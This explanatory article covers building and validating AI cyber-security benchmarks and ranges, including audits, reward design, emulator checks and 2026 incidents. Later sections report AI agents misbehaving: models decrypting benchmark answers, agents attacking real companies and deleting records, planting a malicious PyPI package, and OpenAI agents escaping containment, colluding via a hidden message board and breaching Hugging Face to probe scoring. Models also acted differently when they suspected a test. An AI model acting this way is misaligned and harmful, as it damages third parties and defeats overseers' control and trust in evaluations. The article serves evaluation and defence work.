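The Xiaomi team also tells its agents the exact error type and the function where the crash must happen. An agent that crashes the program elsewhere has therefore failed the task, even if it triggered the right bug. Giving these details makes the task consistent with the check, but easier than working from an ordinary bug report, which may describe only what the user saw.

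### The audit of CyberGym

Ding and Wu audited all 1,507 tasks. They defined the correct bug as the one behind the original crash report, and checked whether the description, the patch and the two builds matched it. They had a language model examine each task twice. Its two answers agreed for 1,400 tasks, and human experts settled the remaining 107. The audit found inconsistencies in 338 tasks, or 22.4 per cent.

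| Problem | Tasks | Possible effect on the main version |
|---|---|---|
| The patched build still has a bug that fits the description | 205 | An input that follows the description crashes both builds and fails |
| The description and the patch concern another bug | 110 | An agent that follows the description triggers the wrong bug |
| Only the description is misleading | 14 | The agent searches in the wrong place |
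| Only the supplied patch is unrelated | 9 | None, because neither the agent nor the check uses it |

In 178 of the 205 tasks in the top row, the patch fixed only part of the bug. In the other 27, the description was broad enough to also cover a different bug. CyberGym's developers had themselves reported 18 incomplete patches and updated the affected builds.

Ding and Wu then examined the inputs from one complete run of the language model GLM-5.3, which had up to four hours for each task. The two-build rule accepted 1,286 of them, a success rate of 85.3 per cent. Of these, 89 triggered a different bug, and for 10 there was too little evidence to tell. The remaining 1,187 triggered the right bug, and counting only those lowers the success rate to 78.8 per cent.

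Repairing the inconsistent tasks would not remove all the false acceptances. Among tasks where the audit had found no problem, 39 of 1,052 accepted inputs (3.7 per cent) triggered another bug. Among tasks where the description and patch concerned the wrong bug, 28 of 70 (40 per cent) did. In those cases the agent may have done what the description asked, in which case the task was at fault.

Excluding unclear cases, the agent failed to trigger the right bug in 285 tasks, and the rule accepted 89 of those failures, a rough false-acceptance rate of 31 per cent. Those 89 made up only about 7 per cent of the accepted inputs because the agent was usually right. If the rule accepted the same share of failures from a weak agent that solved 2 per cent of the tasks, about 94 per cent of that agent's rewards would be wrong. The actual figure would probably be lower, because weaker agents more often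 submit inputs that crash nothing. But CyberGym is clearly safer for testing strong agents than for rewarding weak ones.

These figures are uncertain. The audit relied mainly on reading the code rather than running it. When reviewers checked 90 of the 1,400 tasks on which the model's verdicts were consistent, they overturned two verdicts, both of which had wrongly reported a problem. Nobody has independently checked the verdicts on which bug each input triggered, and a language model made about half of them. The success rates also come from a single run of one model.

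### Rewarding the wrong crash

A reward only for full success gives a weak agent little to learn from. Du, Luu and colleagues (2026), in *Mastermind*, therefore give partial credit on CyberGym. They train a model that writes short plans, which another model carries out. The reward depends mainly on the furthest milestone that the second model reaches:

| Milestone | Reward $r$ | $\ln(1+r)$ |
|---|---|---|
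| No useful progress | 0 | 0 |
| Found the vulnerable code | 0.5 | 0.405 |
| Created an input file | 1.5 | 0.916 |
| Submitted the file | 2.5 | 1.253 |
| Server accepted the file | 4 | 1.609 |
| Program ran but did not crash | 5.5 | 1.872 |
| Wrong crash | 8 | 2.197 |
| Right crash | 12 | 2.565 |

The training reward is the logarithm in the last column, with a small bonus for short plans and a penalty for invalid or timed-out attempts. A wrong crash scores 8 points and the right one 12, so the wrong crash gets 67 per cent of the full score before the logarithm and 86 per cent (2.197 of 2.565) after it.

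The logarithm reduces the last step from 4 points to 0.368, which is less than the 0.511 for creating any input file after finding the code. This counts against Du and colleagues' claim that the large last step keeps full success dominant.

The training algorithm compares attempts at the same task, so the effect of an attempt's reward depends on the other attempts in its group. Suppose that in a group of eight, four attempts get a file accepted by the server but make no further progress, three cause a wrong crash and one causes the right crash. Ignoring the bonus and penalty, the formula from the previous section gives −0.95 for each of the first four, +0.69 for each wrong crash and +1.72 for the right one. Training would therefore make the plans behind the wrong crashes more likely. If only the right crash were rewarded, each wrong crash would score −0.38 and the right one +2.65.

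Dropping the logarithm would help only a little, because the wrong crashes would still score +0.54. Developers could instead give a wrong crash the same reward as an accepted file, at least after the agent has begun to find the right crash.

Despite this weakness, Mastermind's training did not lead to more wrong crashes overall. Du and colleagues tested the planner before and after training with three models on 200 new tasks each, allowing up to eight attempts per task. Across the three models, training reduced the number of tasks that ended with a wrong crash from 62 to 35 and raised the number solved from 352 to 431. With GPT-5.4 mini, the model used during training, wrong crashes barely changed, going from 11 to 12. The agents received feedback between attempts, so they could continue after a wrong crash. These results do not show how the planner would have done with a smaller reward for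 wrong crashes.

### Protecting the check from the agent

The scoring program should run on a separate machine that the agent cannot reach. In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI test broke into the AI company Hugging Face, apparently to learn how the test's scoring worked. The task's own files also need checking for leftovers that could help the agent. *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks* (García-Carrasco, Sanchis and colleagues, 2026) describes a CyberGym task whose source archive contained a leftover built copy of the target program. In 27 of 36 runs, agents used it to test inputs before submitting them. This was harmless, but a leftover patched program or answer file would not have been.

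If the task uses a flag, the scoring program can create a new random one for each run, so a flag copied from a published solution or an earlier run will fail. This does not help if the agent can read the new flag without an attack, for example in the container's settings.

The patched build should stay hidden too, because comparing it with the vulnerable one shows what the developers changed. Ding and Wu's agent could test unlimited inputs on the vulnerable build but received no results from the patched one. Yang and colleagues treat the verdict and the crash report as useful feedback for improving an input, but an agent that sees the full verdict can keep trying inputs until some difference between the builds lets one pass, whatever the cause.

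Repeated submissions also make it more likely that a faulty check will accept a failed attempt. In one run, an agent in the study by García-Carrasco and colleagues submitted 243 different inputs without success. If each had a 0.1 per cent chance of being wrongly accepted, the chance of at least one false acceptance would have been 22 per cent. CyberGym's leaderboard guidance therefore requires a score based only on the final submission.

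The scoring program should replay the agent's submission in a clean container with no network connection, so that anything the agent planted in its own container or started on another machine has no effect. If the attack consists of commands, the agent can submit them as a script, which the scoring program runs against a fresh target with a new flag.

Replays also reveal unstable tasks. For its coding tasks, the Xiaomi team runs the tests eight times with and without the known solution, and requires the same results each time. A task that gives the wrong result in 10 per cent of runs would still pass 43 per cent of the time, so the screening is more likely to catch very unstable tasks than slightly unstable ones.

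Developers also need to read some of the rewarded trajectories. If they read $n$ at random and find no cheating, the upper 95 per cent confidence limit on the true rate of cheating is about $3/n$. After reading 40, the rate could still be as high as 7.5 per cent. They would have to read 300 without finding any cheating to bring the limit down to 1 per cent.

*MiMo-V2.6* describes automating part of this work for coding tasks. An agent attempted each task four times, and an auditing agent compared each solution with the instructions and the reward. Disagreements could point to a faulty test. Another agent searched for ways to cheat, and the developers repaired the environment and repeated the search until it found none. The team kept auditing trajectories during training because the model might find new shortcuts as it improved. When the grading system confirmed that the model had cheated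 on an attempt, it set that attempt's reward to zero before calculating the group's scores.

### Control agents and repeated runs

Submitting a known solution to each task, which should always pass, can reveal faulty tasks before any agent attempts them. Du and colleagues tried CyberGym's own solutions for three tasks that their agents had not solved. All three failed because they crashed the patched build as well as the vulnerable one. The researchers kept these tasks in their 200-task test set, so the highest possible score is 98.5 per cent if no other input can pass.

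A do-nothing agent, which submits an empty or random file, should always fail. CyberGym's developers recommend ten tasks as a representative subset, but García-Carrasco and colleagues found that the known solution to two of them was an empty file, so almost any input would pass. The agents passed these two tasks in 68 of 72 runs. They succeeded in 59 per cent of runs across all ten tasks, and in 50 per cent when these two were excluded.

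Each task also needs several runs with different random starting values, or seeds, because the same agent can get very different results. In García-Carrasco and colleagues' experiments, one small model solved the same task on its first, second and 135th submission in three separate runs. A result should therefore come with a confidence interval. The Wilson interval, which both they and Du and colleagues use, works well even for small samples. For a success rate $\hat{p}$ in $n$ runs, its limits are

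$$\frac{\hat{p} + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}},$$

where $z$ is 1.96 for a 95 per cent interval. Two successes in three runs give an interval from 21 to 94 per cent, so three runs say little about a single task.

Even with 200 tasks, the measured success rates are somewhat uncertain. With GPT-5.5, Mastermind solved 84.5 per cent of the tasks (interval 78.8 to 88.9 per cent). A simpler method, in which the agent learned only from its earlier attempts at the same task, solved 77.0 per cent (interval 70.7 to 82.3 per cent). The overlap between the intervals does not rule out a real difference. Because both methods attempted the same tasks, counting the tasks that only one of them solved would be more informative. The intervals also leave out the variation between training runs, which researchers can measure only by training the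 planner several times with different seeds.

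## Checking the environment against real networks

A reliable score shows that an agent solved its tasks in the test environment. Whether it would do as well on a real network depends on how closely the environment matches that network. *Design Considerations for Building Credible Security Testbeds* (2019), a study of test networks for industrial control systems, defines validation as finding out how accurately a model represents the real system for the model's intended uses.

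How realistic an emulated network needs to be depends on its intended use. *Automated Discovery for Emulytics* (2020) describes a copy of the network at a 2016 supercomputing conference, built entirely from containers. Its developers note that virtual machines running the real devices' operating systems might add nothing to a test of one firewall. They had compared the copy's layout with the network's diagrams, but thought that claims about the real network would need a more rigorous comparison. *Gotham Testbed* (2022) lists four things to match besides layout: each machine's computing resources, its software, the attacker's tools and the quality of the links.

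Developers can save work by starting with the checks that take the least effort. They can check the network's timing first, because a timing fault can also explain a poor result in a two-hour test of an agent. They can then compare the traffic and logs, the effects of single actions, and the performance of a trained agent, in that order, before running trials on a live network.

### Timing and bandwidth under load

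The virtual machines and switches in an emulator share processors. When too many are busy at once, some have to wait, and packets arrive late for reasons unrelated to the network the developers are copying. A port scanner that waits one second for a reply may then report an open port as closed, and the agent will wrongly conclude that the machine does not offer the service on that port.

Heller (2013), in *Reproducible network research with high-fidelity emulation*, looks for delays caused by an overloaded computer by monitoring "network invariants", properties that should hold in every experiment, such as a wired link's constant delay or a queue's fixed capacity. On a link that carries 100 megabits per second with a delay of 5 milliseconds, a 1,500-byte packet takes 0.12 milliseconds to send and should arrive after 5.12 milliseconds. If the logged packets took 40 milliseconds, the computer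 was probably overloaded, and the developers should discard the run and reduce the load.

In *Reproducible network experiments using container-based emulation*, Handigol, Heller and colleagues (2012) tested this kind of emulator by repeating published network experiments. In a Stanford course, 37 students used the emulator to replicate 16 published results. Heller's dissertation gives the number of attempts as 18. The researchers' own examples concern traffic control and router buffer sizes, so they are evidence about timing, not attacks.

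Besides overload, badly configured Linux network software can also produce wrong results, as *On the Fidelity of Network Experiments Using Single Machine Emulation* (2015) warns. Spreading the emulator over several computers adds another source of delay, because the virtual machines also compete for the physical network connecting those computers. *Delay-based Fidelity Monitoring of Distributed Network Emulation* (2023) addresses this problem. The timing check should therefore use the same hardware and the same number of parallel copies as training will, and include a scan of every machine.

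Invariants only compare the emulator with its own settings, so if someone entered 5 milliseconds for a link that really takes 50, every packet will still pass the check. *A Lightweight, Open-Source Network Digital Twin Blueprint for IoT-Edge Environments* (2026) proposes comparing the emulator directly with the real network. The developers choose the measurements that matter and a tolerance for each, such as a median delay within 10 per cent of the real one. A single script then runs the same command on both networks at the same time. The developers decide in advance which runs count as failures, because discarding only the emulator's time-outs later would hide a difference between the two networks.

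### Traffic and logs

The next comparison needs recordings from the real network. For one measurement, such as the length of connections, a common test is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic

$$D = \max_x |F_{\text{real}}(x) - F_{\text{test}}(x)|,$$

where $F(x)$ is the share of connections no longer than $x$. If 30 per cent of connections last under a second on the real network and 68 per cent do on the emulated one, $D$ is at least 0.38. Identical distributions give 0, and distributions that do not overlap give 1.

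*Forensic-Oriented Intrusion Detection Using Synthetic Network Traffic Data and Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) applied this test to synthetic versions of three intrusion datasets. The average over all measurements was 0.38 for CICIDS2017, 0.41 for UNSW-NB15 and 0.34 for Kitsune. The paper calls the synthetic CICIDS2017 data "statistically distinguishable" from the original but still good enough for telling attacks from normal traffic. It also treats the difference as a sign that the synthetic data protects privacy. That does not follow, because a generator could copy a few people's records exactly and still get the overall distribution wrong.

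Statistical significance is a poor standard here because it depends on the amount of data. With 10,000 connections from each network, a $D$ of about 0.02 is significant, and with a million, 0.002 is enough. A tolerance based on what the agent uses is more helpful. If a defender reads alert counts, its developers should compare alerts per machine per step before they compare packet sizes.

Comparing measurements individually also misses patterns over time. Two networks can have the same number of busy minutes, but on one they alternate with quiet minutes and on the other they occur all in a row. A defender with memory would see very different histories. *State Aware Traffic Generation for Real-Time Network Digital Twins* (2025) therefore uses twelve statistics that cover the traffic's distribution, diversity and correlation over time.

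A classifier can look for many differences at once. The developers train it to tell recordings of the real network from recordings of the copy, then test it on recordings it has not seen. With 400 test recordings, half from each network, an accuracy between about 45 and 55 per cent is no better than guessing. An accuracy of 95 per cent shows that the networks differ, but the classifier may have used a shortcut, such as the copy's address range. The developers should remove any such shortcut and train the classifier again. If it relies on the number of failed logins, which the defender also sees, they should correct the simulated users.

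*Knowledge-to-Data* (2026) describes a more practical test for generated wireless traffic, in which a detector is trained on the generated data and then tested on real attacks. This shows whether differences between generated and real traffic affect detection, but not how the network responds when a defender intervenes.

### The effects of single actions

To compare actions, the developers run each one many times from the same starting state in both environments. Suppose an exploit succeeds in 90 of 100 attempts in the simulator and 54 of 100 in the emulator. The gap is 36 points, with a 95 per cent margin of

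$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.90 \times 0.10}{100} + \frac{0.54 \times 0.46}{100}} \approx 0.11,$$

or about 11 points either way. If an attack needs four such steps and gets one attempt at each, it succeeds 66 per cent of the time in the simulator ($0.9^4$) and 9 per cent in the emulator ($0.54^4$).

This calculation assumes that the failures are independent. If they come from random faults such as dropped connections, an attacker with three attempts per step would complete the attack in the emulator 66 per cent of the time. If they come from a patched service, further attempts are useless. The developers therefore need to record why each attempt failed and add the same kind of failure to the simulator.

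Smaller gaps take longer to measure. It takes about 200 attempts in each environment to reliably distinguish a 90 per cent success rate from an 80 per cent one. If each attempt takes 30 seconds and each reset takes five minutes, testing one action in the emulator would take about 18 hours.

Developers have to check whether a defensive action stops the attack and what else it breaks. *COHORT* (2026) argues that simulators cannot reveal the side effects of real configuration changes. Its emulated network runs the software of real network devices. After each configuration change, COHORT replays the attack and automatically checks that permitted connections still work.

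Researchers at KTH Royal Institute of Technology and the Swedish Defence Research Agency describe several such side effects in *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents*. At first, blocking a machine's traffic also stopped its alerts from reaching the monitoring system, so the defender could no longer see what the intruder did there. The researchers had to drop an action that removed user accounts, because the intruder mostly took over the administrator's account, and removing that account broke the machine. Some commands never ran because a queue in the monitoring system was full. The simulated users also switched machines back on after the defender had shut them down, until the researchers removed this ability.

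### From a simulator to a 37-machine range

The Swedish study, from September 2026, also tested whether defenders trained in a simulator could protect the range. It found no comparable test with as large a network or as long an attack, and the earlier tests it lists used fewer than ten machines.

The 37 virtual machines form the network of an organization that manages maintenance, spare parts and salaries. In each two-hour episode, a tool called Lore attacked the network automatically. In its "Guided" setting, Lore kept to the machines on the fastest route to the payroll server. It chose targets more randomly in its "Exploratory" setting and had more actions available. Every 30 seconds, the defender could wait, power off a machine or block a machine's traffic to other subnets.

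The researchers trained two reinforcement-learning agents for 2 million steps each in their own simulator. One trained with accurate alerts and the other with noisy ones, which had a 1 per cent chance each of a false alarm and a missed attack for each possible attack step. They compared these agents with a rule that responded to every alert and a defender that did nothing. Each episode randomly included or left out simulated users and a few unimportant machines. Five people also defended the network, using the monitoring system's dashboard and the same two commands.

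The score combines harm from the attack with lost service. Each machine has ratings from 1 to 5 for confidentiality, integrity and availability. At every step, the defender loses the confidentiality and integrity ratings of each compromised machine, the availability rating of each machine it has powered off, and half the availability rating of each machine it has blocked. For the payroll server, the defender loses 7 points if it is compromised, 5 if it is powered off and 2.5 if it is blocked. The table gives the average loss per episode, so lower numbers are better.

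| Defender | Guided, no users | Guided, users | Exploratory, no users | Exploratory, users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 2,904 | 2,883 | 11,020 | 10,875 |
| Responds to every alert | 4,721 | 9,525 | 11,586 | 12,157 |
| Trained without noise | 6,307 | 13,205 | 12,422 | 14,270 |
| Trained with noise | 3,214 | 5,812 | 7,779 | 8,597 |
| People | – | 2,956 | – | 2,875 |

Against the Guided attacker, doing nothing scored better than every automated defender, with and without users. Against the Exploratory attacker, only the agent trained with noise did better than doing nothing. The automated defenders scored poorly because powering off a workstation lost them 5 points per step, or 1,200 over the 240 steps of an episode, and they had no command to switch it back on. Three such mistakes at the start would lose more points than two hours of unopposed activity by the Guided attacker.

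Simulated users made these mistakes much more common. Against the Guided attacker, they raised losses by 80 per cent for the agent trained with noise, 101 per cent for the rule and 109 per cent for the agent trained without noise. Against the Exploratory attacker, the increase was only 5 to 14 per cent, possibly because its scans already set off alerts among the workstations. In recordings with no attacker, the chance of a false alarm per attack step was 1.7 per cent without users and 3.3 per cent with them. Even the agent trained with noise had therefore trained with less than a third of the false alarms it met in the range.

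The researchers conclude that their reinforcement-learning agents were more efficient overall than the rule, but the table supports this only for the agent trained with noise. The other agent did worse than the rule in all four conditions. Including realistic false alarms in training seems to have mattered more than the choice of learning method.

The two people who faced the Exploratory attacker handled false alarms better than the agent trained with noise, so they lost an average of 1,069 points through their own actions, compared with 5,565 for the agent. The other three faced the Guided attacker and did about as well as a defender that does nothing, and only one of them beat it. Five people are too few for a precise comparison.

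The results for the automated defenders are also uncertain. The study had 134 episodes, about 30 for each automated defender, so each number in the table comes from roughly eight episodes. Against the Exploratory attacker without users, the agent trained with noise had average losses of 7,779, with a standard deviation of 5,723. In some episodes it let the attacker reach the workstations, which greatly increased its losses.

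The ranking depends on how the score weighs service against security. According to the researchers, harm from the Guided attack would have to count roughly 30 per cent more before any of their agents became worth using. The averages in the table roughly support this for episodes without users. With users, the harm would have to count about 3.4 times as much before the agent trained with noise beat doing nothing. Hicks and colleagues advise developers to look beyond the average reward and report which machines the attacker reached, how often, and where the defender acted. A single total would not have shown that the agents here stopped much of the attack but disrupted too much of the network.

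Some of the gap came from faults the simulator did not have. The researchers had mistakenly left a monitoring program off the machine where the attack started, so the defender could never fully expel the attacker, although it could in the simulator. Another mistake kept one type of attack step out of the observations. The researchers had also sorted the monitoring system's alerts by hand after watching a week of activity on the same network, so the sorting would probably work less well on other networks.

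The defender that did nothing also helped find faults. For several rounds, Lore was malfunctioning, and the researchers credited the defenders with stopping it. They noticed the malfunction only when the defender that did nothing performed very well. From then on, they began each day with an undefended run to confirm that the attack worked.

These results are less encouraging than those for CyGIL, whose attackers succeeded in every emulator test, though only on the network they had trained for. The Swedish table compares defenders within the range, so it does not show how much performance each one lost when it moved from the simulator. The range also used simulated users and a simulated attacker, so the defenders were not tested on a live network.

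### The same attack in different log formats

A defender that works in one range may also fail on a network with different monitoring tools. *ARENA* (Barbieri, Ferraz and colleagues, June 2026) tested this by writing the same attack in three log formats. The attack had five stages, from a phishing email to communication with the attacker's server. The researchers added three unrelated events and three harmless ones that looked like attacks, for a total of 11 events.

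The Elastic and Splunk formats both keep all the facts about an event together, but they name the fields differently. The third format, from osquery, puts a program and its network connection in separate rows that share an ID, so a defender has to join the rows to find out which program opened the connection.

Barbieri and colleagues compared two simple rule-based agents that differed only in whether they made this join. In every format, both agents found all five attack stages (recall 1.00) but also raised alarms for the three harmless look-alikes (precision 0.62). With the osquery logs, the agent that made the join named the right program or machine for all five stages, while the other did so for only three (0.60).

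The difference matters when the defender has to respond, because an agent that detects an attack but does not know which program is responsible may stop the wrong program or shut down the whole machine. The two agents would have scored the same on a test that measured only detection.

The test was very small, and the drop to 0.60 comes from two events. The drop was also predictable, because the researchers had built one agent without the ability that the osquery format requires. The experiment shows that their method can locate this kind of failure, but it doesn't measure how common the failure is. They also ran Claude Opus 4.8 once. It scored 1.00 on both measures with the Elastic and Splunk logs and 0.20 with the osquery logs, where it also exceeded the limit on how many records it could read. A single run isn't enough to tell whether the format or chance caused the low score.

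A company can repeat the test cheaply with its own tools. It runs a known attack in a range, exports the logs in its monitoring system's format, and checks whether the agent still identifies the right machines and programs.

### What finishing a 32-step range shows

For language-model attackers, the hardest ranges come closest to a test on a real network. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, built a range that imitates a company network, where a complete attack takes 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over. In *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (2026), Folkerts, Payne and colleagues reported that the best run completed 22 steps. In April 2026, the institute reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts.

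The model succeeded in three of ten attempts, which is enough to prove that it can carry out a long attack without help. Its success rate is less certain. Even on this one network, the 95 per cent confidence interval is 11 to 60 per cent.

The institute says the range is easier than many real networks because it has no active defenders, it lacks common defensive tools, and there is no penalty for setting off alerts. The institute therefore could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended network. The range's designers also built in a complete route to the target. A real network may have no such route, or one that depends on an employee opening an attachment. If only one network in five had a route of similar difficulty, a 30 per cent success rate on the range would correspond to 6 per cent across all of them, before accounting for any defenders.

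A failure on the range is also hard to interpret, because the result depends on how many tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) the model may use. Folkerts and colleagues found that raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59 per cent, with no sign of levelling off. An attacker with more money or time could get further than the test suggests.

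### Supervised trials on live networks

No range contains all the old equipment and forgotten settings of a real organization, so the last stage before deployment is a supervised trial on a live network. For an attacking agent, this trial is a penetration test with the network owner's permission.

In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (December 2025), Lin, Jones and colleagues tested their agent ARTEMIS, six other agents and ten professionals on a real university network with about 8,000 machines in 12 subnets. ARTEMIS came second overall, ahead of nine of the ten professionals. Nine of its eleven reports described real vulnerabilities.

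Some of the differences between ARTEMIS and the professionals came from details that a range designer might never think to include. One old server used encryption so outdated that modern web browsers could not open its page. The professionals gave up on it, but ARTEMIS reached it from the command line and found a flaw. However, ARTEMIS had trouble with graphical interfaces and missed a serious vulnerability that most of the professionals found through one.

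The university had agreed to the trial and set its scope, and researchers watched the agent as it worked and could stop it. The university's IT staff also knew about the test and allowed some suspicious actions that they would normally have interrupted. This made the trial safer but less realistic. The result, which comes from a single university, shows that ARTEMIS can find vulnerabilities on a real network, but it doesn't show whether ARTEMIS could avoid the people defending it.

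A defending agent needs to be introduced more gradually, because its actions can interrupt people's work. It can begin in "shadow mode", where it reads real alerts and records what it would do without running any commands. Staff then review its proposals. If they find no wrongful shutdown in 30 days, the true rate could still be as high as one every ten days, by the same rule of three used when checking trajectories for cheating. Shadow mode also cannot show whether an action would have stopped an intruder. In the next stage, staff approve each action before it runs. After that, the agent can act alone on a few machines the organization can do without. The Swedish researchers consider their agents still far from practical use, mainly because of false alarms.

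### Agents that recognise a test

A realistic network can still give misleading results if the agent recognises that it is being tested and behaves differently. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham, Edkins and colleagues studied how well models recognise tests, using 1,000 prompts and transcripts from tests and real use. Given one example of each, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would pick out the test about 83 per cent of the time, compared with 92 per cent for people. Models have improved considerably since, so the 83 per cent figure is probably out of date.

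A model may recognise a test without changing its behaviour. Anthropic tested for such a change and reported the results in its system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025). In about 13 per cent of the transcripts from an automated safety audit, the model mentioned that it might be in a test. When researchers suppressed the internal signals associated with this suspicion, the model showed misaligned behaviour more often in some experiments. Some of its good behaviour may therefore have depended on the suspicion.

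Recognizing a benchmark can also raise a model's score directly. In 2026, Anthropic described two cases in which Claude Opus 4.6 suspected that a hard web-search question came from a benchmark, worked out which one, and found and decrypted the encrypted answers.

Cyber ranges often contain obvious clues that they are artificial, such as machines called "target1", files called "flag", and no sign of anyone at work. An agent that notices them knows that the network has a way in, so it may keep trying where a real attacker would move on. It may also attack more recklessly because it expects no one to suffer. Either behavior would make test results overstate what the agent would do on a real network. If an agent held back during tests, the results would understate the danger. Agents have also mistaken real systems for simulated ones.

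Developers can measure the effect of such clues by running the same attack on two versions of a network, one with obvious signs of a test and one with ordinary names, files and users. If the agent succeeds in 60 of 100 runs on the first and 40 of 100 on the second, the difference is 20 percentage points, plus or minus about 14. The simulated users may also make the attack harder, so a third version with users but obvious test names would help separate their effect from that of the clues. Developers should also search the agent's recorded reasoning for remarks about being in a test, although an agent can suspect a test without writing it down.

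## How agents under test reached real systems

In 2026, agents under test broke into computers belonging to real organisations. Some agents mistook these systems for part of the exercise, while others recognised that the systems were out of bounds. Several test environments had an internet connection that the developers did not know about. In OpenAI's tests, agents broke through the barriers meant to contain them. The UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave its agents internet access, and some did things it had not approved.

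### Environments that were open by mistake

On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic then checked 141,006 of its own cybersecurity test runs for similar problems. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents across six runs.

All three incidents happened during capture-the-flag exercises in environments from Irregular, an outside testing company. The agents were not supposed to have internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular left the connection open. Anthropic told the agents in their instructions that they were in a simulation without internet access, but not which systems they were allowed to attack.

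In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, which had happened in January in another environment from the same company. The first review had relied on an AI agent to find the relevant transcripts, and the agent missed some. Anthropic found them in August while collecting material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including many from outside cybersecurity, and found no other case as serious.

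| Model | What it reached | What it did when the target looked real |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Other organisations' systems, after failing to abort its task | Anthropic has not yet analysed this in depth |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | A real company whose web domain matched the fictional target's name | Assumed the company was part of the exercise and continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 15 systems that installed its malicious software package, and a security company's database | Explained the evidence away and continued |
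| Internal research model | One company's web application, after scanning about 9,000 targets | Eventually concluded that the target was real and stopped |

Opus 4.7 did the most damage. In four runs it had trouble reaching the simulated target, found the real company online and attacked it instead. The July report says the model took credentials and gained access to a database with several hundred rows of production data. The September report adds that the model deleted records.

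Mythos 5 planted its package on PyPI, the public library of Python software, because a document in the exercise said that the fictional company's staff would install a package of that name. It needed an email address to register, and at one point it looked for money to pay for a phone number so that it could get the email address. The package was online for about an hour before PyPI's security systems removed it. Anthropic believes that all 15 systems belonged to security companies that routinely install new packages to check them. One of these systems leaked its login details, which Mythos 5 used to enter its owner's live database.

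Anthropic began its review on 23 July, identified the first three incidents by the next day and notified the organisations on 27 July. The earliest of the three dated from April and had gone unnoticed for about three months, while the January incident took about seven months to find. Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic could initially reach had detected the break-in.

Other developers, including Meta and Google, had similar cases. In an OpenAI test that Irregular ran, a fictional target again shared its name with a real domain. According to *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, OpenAI said this incident was separate from the attack on Hugging Face.

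### The intrusion into Hugging Face

The agents that attacked Hugging Face were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must use a particular vulnerability to obtain a flag. OpenAI describes the intended limits on the agents in its technical report of August 2026. Each agent worked in its own container, with no direct internet connection. It could install software through Artifactory, an internal package server that many agents shared. Under the instructions, an agent could use only the specified vulnerability and would fail if it got the flag any other way.

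The package server became both a way out and a way for agents to communicate. They had started using it for these purposes two months before the attack, during training on unrelated tasks:

| Date (2026) | What the agents did | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 8–13 May | Tried to reach the internet through the server and began leaving each other messages on it | No response reported |
| 26 May | Reached the internet through the server | Around this time, an internal team noticed messages and forbidden internet access |
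| 26–27 June | Gained administrator rights on the server | Investigated an alert but let the evaluation continue |
| 4–6 July | Overloaded the server until it failed | Took it offline, then removed shared credentials and blocked the known flaws |
| 7–8 July | Reached the internet through another flaw | Resumed cybersecurity evaluations on 7 July |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Had not yet noticed |
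| 19–20 July | Gained control of more of OpenAI's own research systems | Investigated an alert, linked its agents to the Hugging Face attack and stopped the tests |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed some warning signs and failed to act on others. The company says the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board or understand its significance. It acknowledges in hindsight that some early signals could have led to a faster response.

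The agents found Hugging Face users' credentials on the internet and used them to upload malicious datasets. When Hugging Face's servers processed these files, the agents gained access to internal information and eventually ran their own commands on 41 workers, the server programs that handle uploaded datasets. They also took production credentials and some private data, and copied four private code repositories. During the attack, they used a customer's account on another online service and broke into a program that a customer was running on the cloud platform Modal.

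Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company noticed the attack through a monitoring system that uses language models to sort security alerts. Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July, about two days after the attack began. On 16 July it announced the break-in, without knowing who was responsible, and said it had reported the attack to law enforcement. It had found no tampering with public models or datasets. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected. OpenAI did not find evidence of its agents' involvement until 20 July, nine days after the attack began.

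Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, examined the agents' messages and recorded reasoning. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) estimate that about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 joined the attack. The agents sent over 70,000 messages and files. About 95 per cent of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent, and the rest ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

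Many of the agents had tasks that were probably impossible. In OpenAI's tests, no model had solved any of 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks. These unsolved tasks made up 22 per cent of the benchmark but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

The agents soon worked out how to calculate the flags without attacking anything. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and believed that a scoring program would check their transcripts and reject any flag they had not obtained with the specified vulnerability. They spent days looking for ways to fool this program, and hoped to find clues on Hugging Face about how it worked. OpenAI was not using such a program, so an agent could have passed by submitting its calculated flag, and the attack on Hugging Face could not have improved the agents' scores.

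Both accounts of the motive describe an attempt to cheat, but they differ slightly on what the agents wanted. In its technical timeline, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), Hugging Face inferred that the agent wanted the benchmark's data and solutions. Wijk and colleagues found that learning about the scoring mattered more, because many agents were already convinced that their tasks had no proper solution. Their account has better support on this point, since they could read the agents' reasoning, while Hugging Face could see only the agents' actions.

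According to Wijk and colleagues, agents recognised that the attack was out of scope and unethical, but joined because they thought it would help the group. Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90 per cent took part. At least one agent refused, and called the activity malicious in reasoning quoted in a reader's comment on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*.

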